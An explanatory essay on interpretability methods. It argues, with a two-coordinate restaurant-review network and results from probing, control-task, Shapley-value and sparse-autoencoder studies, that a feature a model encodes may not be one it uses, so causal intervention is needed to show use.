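# Why a feature that a model encodes may not be one it uses, and the case for causal explanation

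## What a model encodes and what it uses

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. A network turns an input, such as the text of a restaurant review, into successive layers of numbers and computes its output from the last layer. These numbers are called *activations*, and each layer's activations form a vector, often with thousands of entries. Anyone who has the network can read every entry exactly, but it is much harder to find out what the entries represent and which of them affect the output.

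*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, distinguishes what knowledge a model encodes from why it makes a given prediction. For example, researchers may be able to recover the grammatical structure of a source sentence from a machine-translation system's activations, which shows that the system encodes that structure. But the system might still translate without using it. Why a model makes a prediction is a causal question, and listing what its activations contain does not answer it.

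A model can encode many features and use only some of them. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) call it a "prevailing misconception" that finding what a model encodes also shows what it uses. They mention a hiring model, where it matters whether gender affects the scores more than experience does. An applicant's gender may be easy to recover from such a model's activations simply because it correlates with names, schools and hobbies, so an auditor who relied on this alone could wrongly accuse the model of scoring applicants by gender.

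In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This figure measures wording, since the classification depended largely on verbs like "encodes" and "mediates". They attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

### The basic terms

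A *concept* is a property of an input that people can name, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a review praises the service. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, and allow that networks may have concepts that humans have no words for. Claims that a model produced an output *because of* a feature are nearly always about named concepts.

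A *feature* is the part of the activations that someone takes to stand for a concept. It is usually a direction in the space of activation vectors, so its value is a weighted sum of a vector's entries. Definitions differ on whether a feature must play a causal role in the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues make this part of the definition. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as just a subspace, and what it means or does must be shown by further evidence. The second definition is better suited to asking whether a model uses a feature, because it leaves the answer open.

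A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled inputs, record the activations at some layer, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the test data, the concept is *encoded*, or "decodable", at that layer. This procedure doesn't use the network's output. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare it to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

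Finding out whether a model uses a feature requires an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to take. Millière and Buckner borrow their account of causation from the interventionist school in philosophy of science: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while every other variable stays fixed. Similarly, a model *uses* a feature if changing that feature, with the rest held fixed, would change the output. This is a *counterfactual* claim, meaning a claim about what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different.

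### A network with two coordinates

Suppose a network labels restaurant reviews as positive (1) or negative (0). Its last hidden state (the activations just before the output) has only two coordinates. The first, *a*, is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 otherwise, and the network copies it as the output. The second, *b*, is 1 if the review praises the service and 0 otherwise. Well-run restaurants tend to have both good food and good service, so *a* and *b* agree on 90 of 100 test reviews.

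| Number of reviews | *a* (food) | *b* (service) | Output | Output after flipping *b* | Output after flipping *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A probe trained for service on this hidden state will get a perfect score, because it need only put all its weight on *b*. The value of *b* also predicts the network's output. Guessing "positive" when *b* is 1 and "negative" when it is 0 is right 90 times in 100. A researcher who saw both results might naturally conclude that the network calls reviews positive partly because they praise the service.

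Now flip *b* on every review, leave *a* alone, and recompute the output. No output changes. Flip *a* instead and all 100 change.

The output correlates with *b* because of a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two variables correlate although neither affects the other. Here the confounder is the restaurant's management, which influences both the food and the service. The figure of 90 in 100 therefore depends on the restaurants as well as the network. In a city where good cooking and good service were unrelated, *b* could match the same network's output only half the time, but the flip counts would still be 0 and 100. A better probe would not have helped, since this one was already perfect.

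The split between what a model encodes and what it uses also appears in large models, though it is less clean. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the features a truth probe weighted most heavily overlapped by only about 12% with the features the model's True/False answer was most sensitive to.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

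The example mixes several kinds of evidence, and there is a standard way to sort them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges questions about cause and effect on three levels:

- *Association*: what does seeing one thing tell us about another? (What does a symptom tell me about a disease?)
- *Intervention*: what happens if we do something? (If I take aspirin, will my headache go?)
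- *Counterfactual*: what would have happened had things been different? (Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?)

Answering a question at one of these levels requires information from that level or a higher one, and no amount of data from lower levels can replace it.

In the restaurant network, the associational quantity is P(output = 1 | *b* = 1), the share of positive outputs among reviews where *b* happens to be 1. It is 45 out of 50, or 0.9, compared with 0.1 where *b* is 0. The interventional quantity is P(output = 1 | do(*b* = 1)), where "do" means that someone sets *b* to 1 on every review. It is 50 out of 100, and setting *b* to 0 on every review gives the same result, so the observed difference of 0.8 disappears under intervention.

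No analysis of the recorded values of *b* and the output could have shown that flipping *b* changes none of the first network's outputs, because a network that does use *b* can produce identical records. A second network could store *b* alongside a different coordinate, *c*, which is 1 on exactly the ten reviews where food and service disagree. It outputs the value of *b*, reversed whenever *c* is 1, so it gives the same output as the first network on every review. A probe for service is again perfect, and *b* again predicts the output 90 times in 100. But flipping *b* while leaving *c* alone changes all 100 outputs.

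Someone who could also see *a* in the first network could infer more. On the ten reviews where the coordinates disagree, the output matches *a* every time. If the output depends only on *a* and *b*, "copies *a*" is the only rule that fits the table. But that assumption is causal knowledge, and it comes from how the example was built. With a real layer, the corresponding assumption is often safe, because the layer may be the only input to the rest of the network. But a real layer can have thousands of coordinates, so any dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and a great many rules will fit the data.

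An association can even have the opposite sign from the causal effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which about 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The confounder is a natural resistance to the disease. Resistant patients tend to survive, and they are also the ones who show the symptom for which doctors prescribe the drug.

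The confounder can also be inside the model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. The activations at one layer might predict refusal accurately only because another concept, encoded in earlier layers, affects both the activations and the refusal. In their view, accurate prediction supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but claiming that the layer computes refusal requires more evidence. If researchers then replace the activations and the frequency of refusals changes, they can say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They still have not shown that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network could produce the same behaviour.

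The step from intervention to counterfactual is easier to miss. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which a coin flip decides who gets a treatment. In the first, the treatment does nothing and half the patients recover. In the second, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if left untreated. In both worlds, a trial would show 50% recovery with or without the treatment. But a patient who received the treatment and died would also have died without it in the first world, and would have lived without it in the second.

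To show that *b* is idle, one has to count the flips review by review, as the table does. The averages are not enough, because setting *b* to 1 and then to 0 gave 50 positive outputs each time, which would also happen if *every* output depended on *b* but the changes cancelled. For *a*, the averages are enough. Setting *a* to 1 makes all 100 outputs positive and setting it to 0 makes none positive, so every review's output must flip. Bareinboim and colleagues present a variable that simply copies another as one of the exceptional cases where interventions settle the counterfactuals. They also prove that such cases are extremely rare, since any two of the levels have zero chance of coinciding in a causal system drawn at random.

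Counterfactuals are hard to test in medicine because, as Pearl points out, nobody can re-run the experiment on a treated patient to see how that patient would have fared without the drug. They are easier to test in a network, where one can feed in the same review, keep the same weights, change a single coordinate and observe the output. Bareinboim and colleagues note in a footnote that, in general, anyone who has the mechanism itself can simulate it and compute any causal quantity directly.

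That advantage covers the activations but not the concepts in the input. We can compute exactly what the output would have been had *b* been 0. To find what it would have been had this diner disliked the service, we would need a review that nobody wrote, and that review might also have differed in tone, length, or what it said about the food. Gat and colleagues note that producing the true counterfactual text would require knowing the complete process that generated the original, so in practice researchers use approximations. A real network also has no coordinate labelled "service". Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

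### What it takes to represent something

The distinction between encoding and use predates language models. Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when a state inside a system represents something rather than merely varying with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions from that debate into tests for neural networks.

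Harding's opening example concerns BERT, an early language model from Google, trained further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Imagine that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and that a researcher suggests it took "waltzes" for a verb. For that explanation to be true or false, there has to be some fact about what the model represents. A pattern of activations represents a property, on Harding's account, if it meets these conditions:

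1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a given input.

Probes test the first of these conditions, that the activations h contain information about a property Z. This information is measured by the mutual information I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the uncertainty about Z before seeing the activations minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing them. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low error guarantees that the information is there. Millière and Buckner, who adopt the same three conditions, say that standard probing gives evidence only for this one.

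To test whether a model uses the information it encodes about a property, researchers can reduce that information in an activation vector, leave the vector otherwise unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse. Harding acknowledges that this is difficult because the relevant information is what the later layers decode, and nobody knows how they decode it. Probes therefore have to be used in place of the unknown decoder.

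Misrepresentation is meant to explain failures like the one with "waltzes". In the restaurant network, a sarcastic review might set *a* to 1 although the diner hated the food. The output would then be positive, and the wrong value of *a* would explain the mistake. A wrong value of *b* couldn't explain a mistake in the output, because no later step depends on *b*. So *b* meets the first condition, since a probe reads it perfectly, but it fails the second and has no errors of the kind that interest Harding.

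Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation but does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient, since philosophers still disagree about the details. The conditions draw heavily on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, in which an internal state represents something when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs its task. The task matters because a system can use a feature for one task and not for another. If the restaurant network had a second output that predicted the size of the tip by copying *b*, the network would use *b* for tips but not for the verdict on the review.

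Harding's test counts a feature as used only if removing it makes the model's output worse. That makes sense when the aim is to explain how a system succeeds at a task, but an auditor usually wants to know whether the output changes at all. A hiring model that marks women down might become more accurate if someone removed the information about gender from its activations. Taken literally, the model would then fail the test for using gender, even though gender had been changing its scores.

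## Testing whether a concept is encoded, and why a pass does not show use

The probe on the restaurant network was easy to judge because the concept had its own coordinate and the probe got every review right. In a real network, information about a concept is usually spread across many coordinates, and a probe might be right 83% of the time. Whether that accuracy shows that the network encodes the concept depends on the kind of classifier and the baselines.

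### The probing procedure

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes the tense of a sentence's main verb. They first freeze the model's weights, because otherwise training the probe could put the concept into the activations. Then they record an activation vector *h* for each sentence, label the sentences "past" or "present" by hand or with a parser, and train the probe to predict the label from *h* alone. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(W*h* + k), where W and k are the only quantities it learns and g turns the result into probabilities. Some researchers instead use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can also pick up non-linear patterns. Finally, they compare the probe's accuracy on new sentences with baselines.

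The simplest baseline is to guess the most common label every time, which is right 70% of the time if 70% of the sentences are in the past tense. A stricter baseline is the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image-recognition networks with pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. Before the network was trained, a linear probe could identify the colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Other pictures showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the untrained network identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

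*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares results like these to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. The standard statistics of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that probing and other methods, including causal ones, can likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe that beats guessing therefore shows that the information reaches the layer, but to credit the network's training, the probe must score higher than it does on the untrained copy.

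### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can also do well because it is a good classifier. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could work out the grammar of a sentence itself, using the activations only as a record of the words.

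This worry applies to most current language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, two different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors at the last word, and that training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several models and found no identical vectors.

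The theorem implies that a model encodes every property of its input in the strict sense of Harding's first condition, that activations carry information about the property. No experiment is needed to show this. If the text determines the value of Z and the activations identify the text, then knowing the activations leaves no uncertainty about Z. So H(Z | h) = 0, and the mutual information I(Z; h) takes its largest possible value, H(Z). This holds for tense and also for whether the text has an even number of commas. But the theorem doesn't establish how hard the information is to extract. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were only 0.001 apart. A probe's score can show how *easily* a classifier of a given kind recovers the concept.

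To correct for this, Hewitt and Liang measure how well the probe could do by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". For the *control task*, they give each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

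They tried this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks:

| Probe | Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
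| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the MLP does nearly as well on random tags, so it could have memorised the real ones too, and its 97.3% accuracy on them is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Reducing the MLP to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help.

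Selectivity also changes how the layers compare. Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, which barely beats an untrained network, but layer 2 has clearly higher selectivity than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can identify words more easily from layer 1, and that it gets many tags right from word identity alone. If so, the small difference in accuracy reflects how easily the probe can identify words, and is weak evidence of which layer better represents parts of speech.

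*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang build their control tasks. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal way to solve such a task is pure memorisation, so the task is a poor match for one that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with a method that prompts the language model for the label instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. This assumption looks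 doubtful, because a tag that depends only on the word can be looked up from any activations that identify the word.

I think the control should match the shortcut a probe might take, as it does in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). The paper trains probes to predict whether copying in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover an answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

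A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Some of the probes in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) did not train reliably. The paper attributes this to the probes or their training, and warns against concluding that the model lacked the information. Given what Nikolaou and colleagues proved, that conclusion would usually be false.

### Training a model on data where the property never varies

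A probe that passes every check can show that a model makes tense easy to recover, but not that the model does so because its task requires tense. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that explanation by training models on data in which tense could not help.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers started with the 392,702 training pairs in MultiNLI and kept only those in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. They built two more datasets in the same way, one where the subject of the main clause was always singular and one where the object was.

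On each dataset they trained four kinds of model. The simplest adds up the vectors of a sentence's words. The other three are BiLSTMs (recurrent networks that read the sentence in both directions), which differ in how they combine the results into one sentence vector. They also trained a comparison model of each kind on an equally large sample of ordinary MultiNLI pairs. Then they froze all the models and trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to recover the property from the sentence vectors. The probing data did contain both tenses, and both singular and plural nouns. No word that carried the property appeared in both the training and test parts of the probing data, so the probe could not rely on memorising those words.

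For the BiLSTM that averages its hidden states, the probes scored as follows, where guessing would score 50%:

| Property | Value in the controlled data | Training pairs | Probe, controlled model | Probe, comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Past | 69,652 | 82.79% | 82.93% |
| Subject number | Singular | 102,452 | 78.81% | 79.53% |
| Object number | Singular | 43,178 | 75.48% | 76.11% |

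The results for the other models were similar. Across all twelve comparisons, the largest gap was 2.6 points, and in two of them the controlled model scored higher. The controlled models' performance on their own task had not suffered either. On past-tense test pairs, the controlled averaging BiLSTM got 65.08% right, compared with 63.53% for its comparison model. No one could have told from the probing scores alone which models had trained on data where tense varied.

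The control was imperfect in two ways. Ravichander and colleagues used a parser and simple rules to find the past-tense sentences, and on the original probing data those rules agreed with the existing labels for only 89% of sentences, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. They also fixed the property only in the main clause. In the singular-subject data, for example, objects could still be plural, so distinguishing singular from plural nouns might still have been useful to a model. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain why the scores are so close, but because of them "never varied" is slightly too strong.

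### Where the unneeded information comes from

One source is earlier training. The models started from GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a list of 300 numbers learned from a large body of text. A probe on such a model therefore measures the results of both rounds of training. To separate them, Ravichander and colleagues trained the models again on the full MultiNLI data, starting from random word vectors. For the averaging BiLSTM, probe accuracy fell from 82.48% to 61.4% for tense, from 76.53% to 67.68% for subject number, and from 72.29% to 63.87% for object number.

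Without the pretrained vectors, the tense probe lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The models also became worse at inference, dropping from 70.05% to 63.33%, so some of the probe's decline may reflect a weaker model overall. This experiment used no transformers, but the point should apply more strongly to them, because a language model adapted to a narrow task has had far more pretraining than a table of word vectors.

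Pretraining is not the whole explanation, though. When Ravichander and colleagues repeated the controlled experiment with random word vectors, the tense probe scored 63.07% on the controlled model and 63.75% on the comparison model. Both scores are well above 50% and still nearly equal.

They then built an artificial task that avoids the problems of real text. The network receives two strings of the letters *a* and *b*, and the right answer is "entailed" if they start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a letter *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, and the network had no pretraining from which it could have learned to encode it. The network solved the task with 100% accuracy. A classifier could still tell from the network's sentence vectors whether a string had contained a *c*, with 90.3% accuracy compared with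 50.2% for guessing.

The *c* probably remains because it is in the input, and a network tends to pass on much of its input unless something stops it, as the untrained image networks show. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Information that does not affect the output adds no error, so training does not push the network to remove it. The exception is when the network has little space. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the network from 10 to 600 hidden units. The small networks solved the task as well as the large ones, but the *c* was harder to recover from the small networks.

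Training can still remove some unneeded information. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify pictures by one property, the other properties became harder to decode than before training, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. This could also happen to a useful property. When either shape or colour was enough to determine the right answer, AlexNet came to encode colour almost perfectly, but shape became harder to decode in some layers than in the untrained network. So a property's decodability is a poor guide even to how well it predicts the right answer.

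### "Not needed" is weaker than "ignored"

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy cannot reveal which information a model relies on. I think this is right, but the inference experiments do not quite give an example of a model that encodes tense without using it. They show that the models did not need tense, but the models could still have used it.

In the restaurant example, suppose that every training review praised the service, so *b* was always 1. A network that outputs *a* would get every training review right. So would a network that outputs 1 when *a* + *b* is 2 and 0 otherwise, because the two rules give the same output when *b* is 1. On a review that praises the food but not the service, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The second network therefore uses *b*, by this report's definition, although its task never required it to.

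The same could be true of the models trained on past-tense pairs. Their training never penalised them for depending on tense, because the data contained no case where doing so would cause a mistake. To find out whether they ignored tense, one would have to change it and see whether their answers changed.

The artificial task supports the stronger conclusion that the network encodes information it does not use. In that task the *c* did vary, and the network was always right, whether or not a pair of strings contained a *c*. Deleting the *c* from a pair does not change the correct answer. Assuming that the network's perfect record extends to the edited pair, its answer does not change either. This argument depends heavily on perfect accuracy, because an irrelevant property could influence the mistakes of a BiLSTM that is right about 65% of the time.

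Whether a network uses a feature can depend on what we count as its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a network whose last state is a label Z, equal to 0 or 1. It gives class zero a score of 0 and class one a score of Z − 2, then picks the class with the higher score. Since Z − 2 is either −2 or −1, it always picks class zero. Z affects the scores, and anyone who can see them can work out Z exactly, but it never affects the decision. An auditor who claims that the network uses Z therefore has to say whether the claim is about the scores or the decision.

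The opposite mistake is to treat a wrong answer as proof that the model did not use the correct answer it encoded. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of guessing. The paper takes this as support for the hypothesis that the information was "present but not used". But the encoded information may have raised the correct answer's score while another answer still scored higher. Distinguishing these possibilities would require removing that information and checking whether the scores change.

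### Predicting the activations from the concepts

Scores from ordinary probes are also hard to compare across concepts. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from wav2vec2, a speech model. At the best layer for each task, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two tasks have different numbers of labels and may not be equally hard, so the higher score doesn't mean that the speaker's identity matters more to the representation.

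Their *encoding probe* reverses the usual direction of prediction, using a regression to reconstruct the activations from a list of named concepts. They measure its error as the share of variance in the activations that it leaves unexplained, 1 − R². Then they leave out one group of concepts, refit the regression and measure how much the error grows. The increase is that group's contribution beyond the others. This also helps with correlated concepts. If part of speech seems decodable only because a decoding probe recognises words, then dropping part of speech from the regression should not increase the error as long as word identity stays in.

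The two kinds of probe can disagree. In a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could identify speech sounds from the top layers with some success. But speech sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers, while speaker identity accounted for nearly everything. In BERT, grammatical features contributed to the reconstruction even when the regression already included information about the words, which counts against the grammar probes only detecting words.

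A large contribution does not show that the model uses the concept. Shen and colleagues say explicitly that their method is observational and cannot establish a causal role. The restaurant network shows why. Its hidden state consists of *a* and *b*, which have equal variance. If we leave *b* out of the regression, we can partly reconstruct it from *a*, since their correlation is 0.8, and 18% of the total variance remains unexplained. If we leave out *a* instead, 18% is again unexplained. The output depends entirely on *a*, but the two concepts contribute equally by this measure because the encoding probe does not use the output.

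### Probes as a source of hypotheses

Researchers now largely accept that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) calls the distinction between available information and causal use well established. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses about which properties might matter and where, then testing those hypotheses with causal methods. Amnesic probing, for example, removes the probed information and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

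They also consider probes suitable for auditing a model for sensitive information and for comparing layers. Comparing layers needs care, because the ranking of ELMo's layers depended on the measure. Their reporting standards would catch some of these problems by requiring control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, and results across several random seeds and data splits. For a monitor that only has to detect something, a probe may be enough without a causal test.

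A probe is a better source of hypotheses about which features a model uses than random guessing, judging by the truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that the probe weighted heavily but that ranked low for influence on the answer, 6% of the model's True/False answers changed. Removing the same number of random features changed 1%. Removing features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, but the probe's weights alone could not have identified that group.

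## Attribution scores, feature labels and descriptions in words

Many explanations of models don't use probes, but instead divide credit for a prediction among the inputs, label an internal feature, or describe an activation in a few sentences of English. All three kinds are scored, and a feature that the model never uses can score well on each.

### Shapley values

An attribution method gives each input of a model a share of the credit for one prediction. Many such methods use *Shapley values*, which come from game theory. When several players earn a sum together, a player's Shapley value is the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write it as

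φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

where M is the number of inputs, R runs over all the orders, S_R is the set of inputs that come before input i in order R, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

A model can't run with inputs missing, so someone has to decide what v(S) means. There are two common choices:

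- *Conditional* (or observational): v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over cases that happen to have these values for the inputs in S.
- *Interventional*: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the average output when someone sets the inputs in S to these values and draws the others from the data as if they were unrelated to S.

Suppose a model outputs x₁, and a second input x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest. For a case where both are 1, the values are:

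| Known inputs | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The total credit to divide is 0.5. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first gets all of it, because knowing either one reveals the output, so each input averages 0.25 over the two orders. In the interventional version, setting x₂ never changes the average output, so x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets nothing.

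For the restaurant network, food (*a*) and service (*b*) agree on only 90 of the 100 reviews. On a review that praises both, the conditional version scores *a* at 0.3 and *b* at 0.2. On a review that praises the food but not the service, it scores *a* at 0.7 and *b* at −0.2, as if the poor service had counted against the restaurant. The interventional version scores *a* at 0.5 and *b* at 0 on both reviews, which agrees with the finding that flipping *b* never changes the output.

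### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, recommended the interventional version for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their argument that the interventional version runs the model on inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. In the example above, computing v for x₂ alone means running the model with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination nobody has seen.

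*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives a further reason to prefer the conditional version. Models that learn from data tend to use all their inputs to some degree. Unused inputs are therefore rare outside contrived examples, so it matters little that the interventional version gives them no credit.

The main question is whether a model's behaviour on inputs that never occur should count. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and one model outputs x₁, another outputs x₂ and a third outputs their average. All three produce the same outputs, and the conditional version splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂ in each. The interventional version gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model, all of it to x₂ in the second, and half to each in the third. Correlations change, and the three models will make different predictions once x₁ and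 x₂ differ, though a defender of the conditional version can fairly say that these differences have not affected any real case so far.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They tested one purpose, showing loan applicants what to change, on a model that predicts defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model an input's interventional value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction falls when the input is set to its average. Even so, an applicant deciding what to change needs to know this quantity.

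In their other test, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few inputs from each correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes that the model had ignored but that correlated with the ones it used. A biologist wants to know about the disease and has little interest in which of several correlated genes the model happened to pick.

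The interventional version is the right one for asking whether a model predicted something because of a given input. Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most uses of explainable AI. They also show that the conditional version can mislead. In a model they trained to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, it gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input. They suggest that such credit could help detect bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive attribute through its correlates. In the hiring example, a conditional score for gender could show that the model's scores differ between men and women, but not that changing only an applicant's gender would change the score.

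A reader therefore needs to know which version produced a score, and may not be able to tell from the method's name. According to Chen and colleagues, SHAP, the best-known method, was defined by the conditional version, but its inventors used the interventional version in practice as an approximation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) defines SHAP by the interventional version and calls that the most common choice.

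Even an interventional score of zero does not prove that the model ignores an input. In a linear model, an applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weights it. The scores also apply only to the model's inputs. A language model's inputs are words or parts of words, so a concept like "praises the service" has no score of its own.

### Labels for sparse autoencoder features

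Sparse autoencoders are used to explain models in terms of their internal features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations accurately from a few active entries in a large dictionary of features. Training does not give the features names. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

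To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the passages where it is most active and writes down what they have in common, such as "apologies". The label is then scored on how well it predicts where the feature is active in other text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, trace the automated form of this procedure to work by OpenAI researchers on single neurons in GPT-2. Those researchers pointed out that the score does not show whether a label captures what a neuron does or something correlated with it.

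This leaves open whether the label names the right concept and what the feature does once it is active. In the restaurant network, "praises the service" would be the wrong label for *a*, but it would correctly predict the value of *a* on 90 of the 100 reviews. The same label is right for *b* and would get a perfect score, but *b* has no effect on the output. The score compares the label only with the feature's activity, so it does not depend on how the rest of the network uses the feature.

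Joshi and colleagues therefore class these labels as evidence of association. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that labels can score high even on random structure. A random feature may respond to some words more than others, and a label listing those words will predict its activity well. Probes, similarly, can recover a lot from untrained networks. So a high score does not even show that the feature reflects something the model learned. Switching the feature off would test whether the model uses it.

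### Natural language autoencoders

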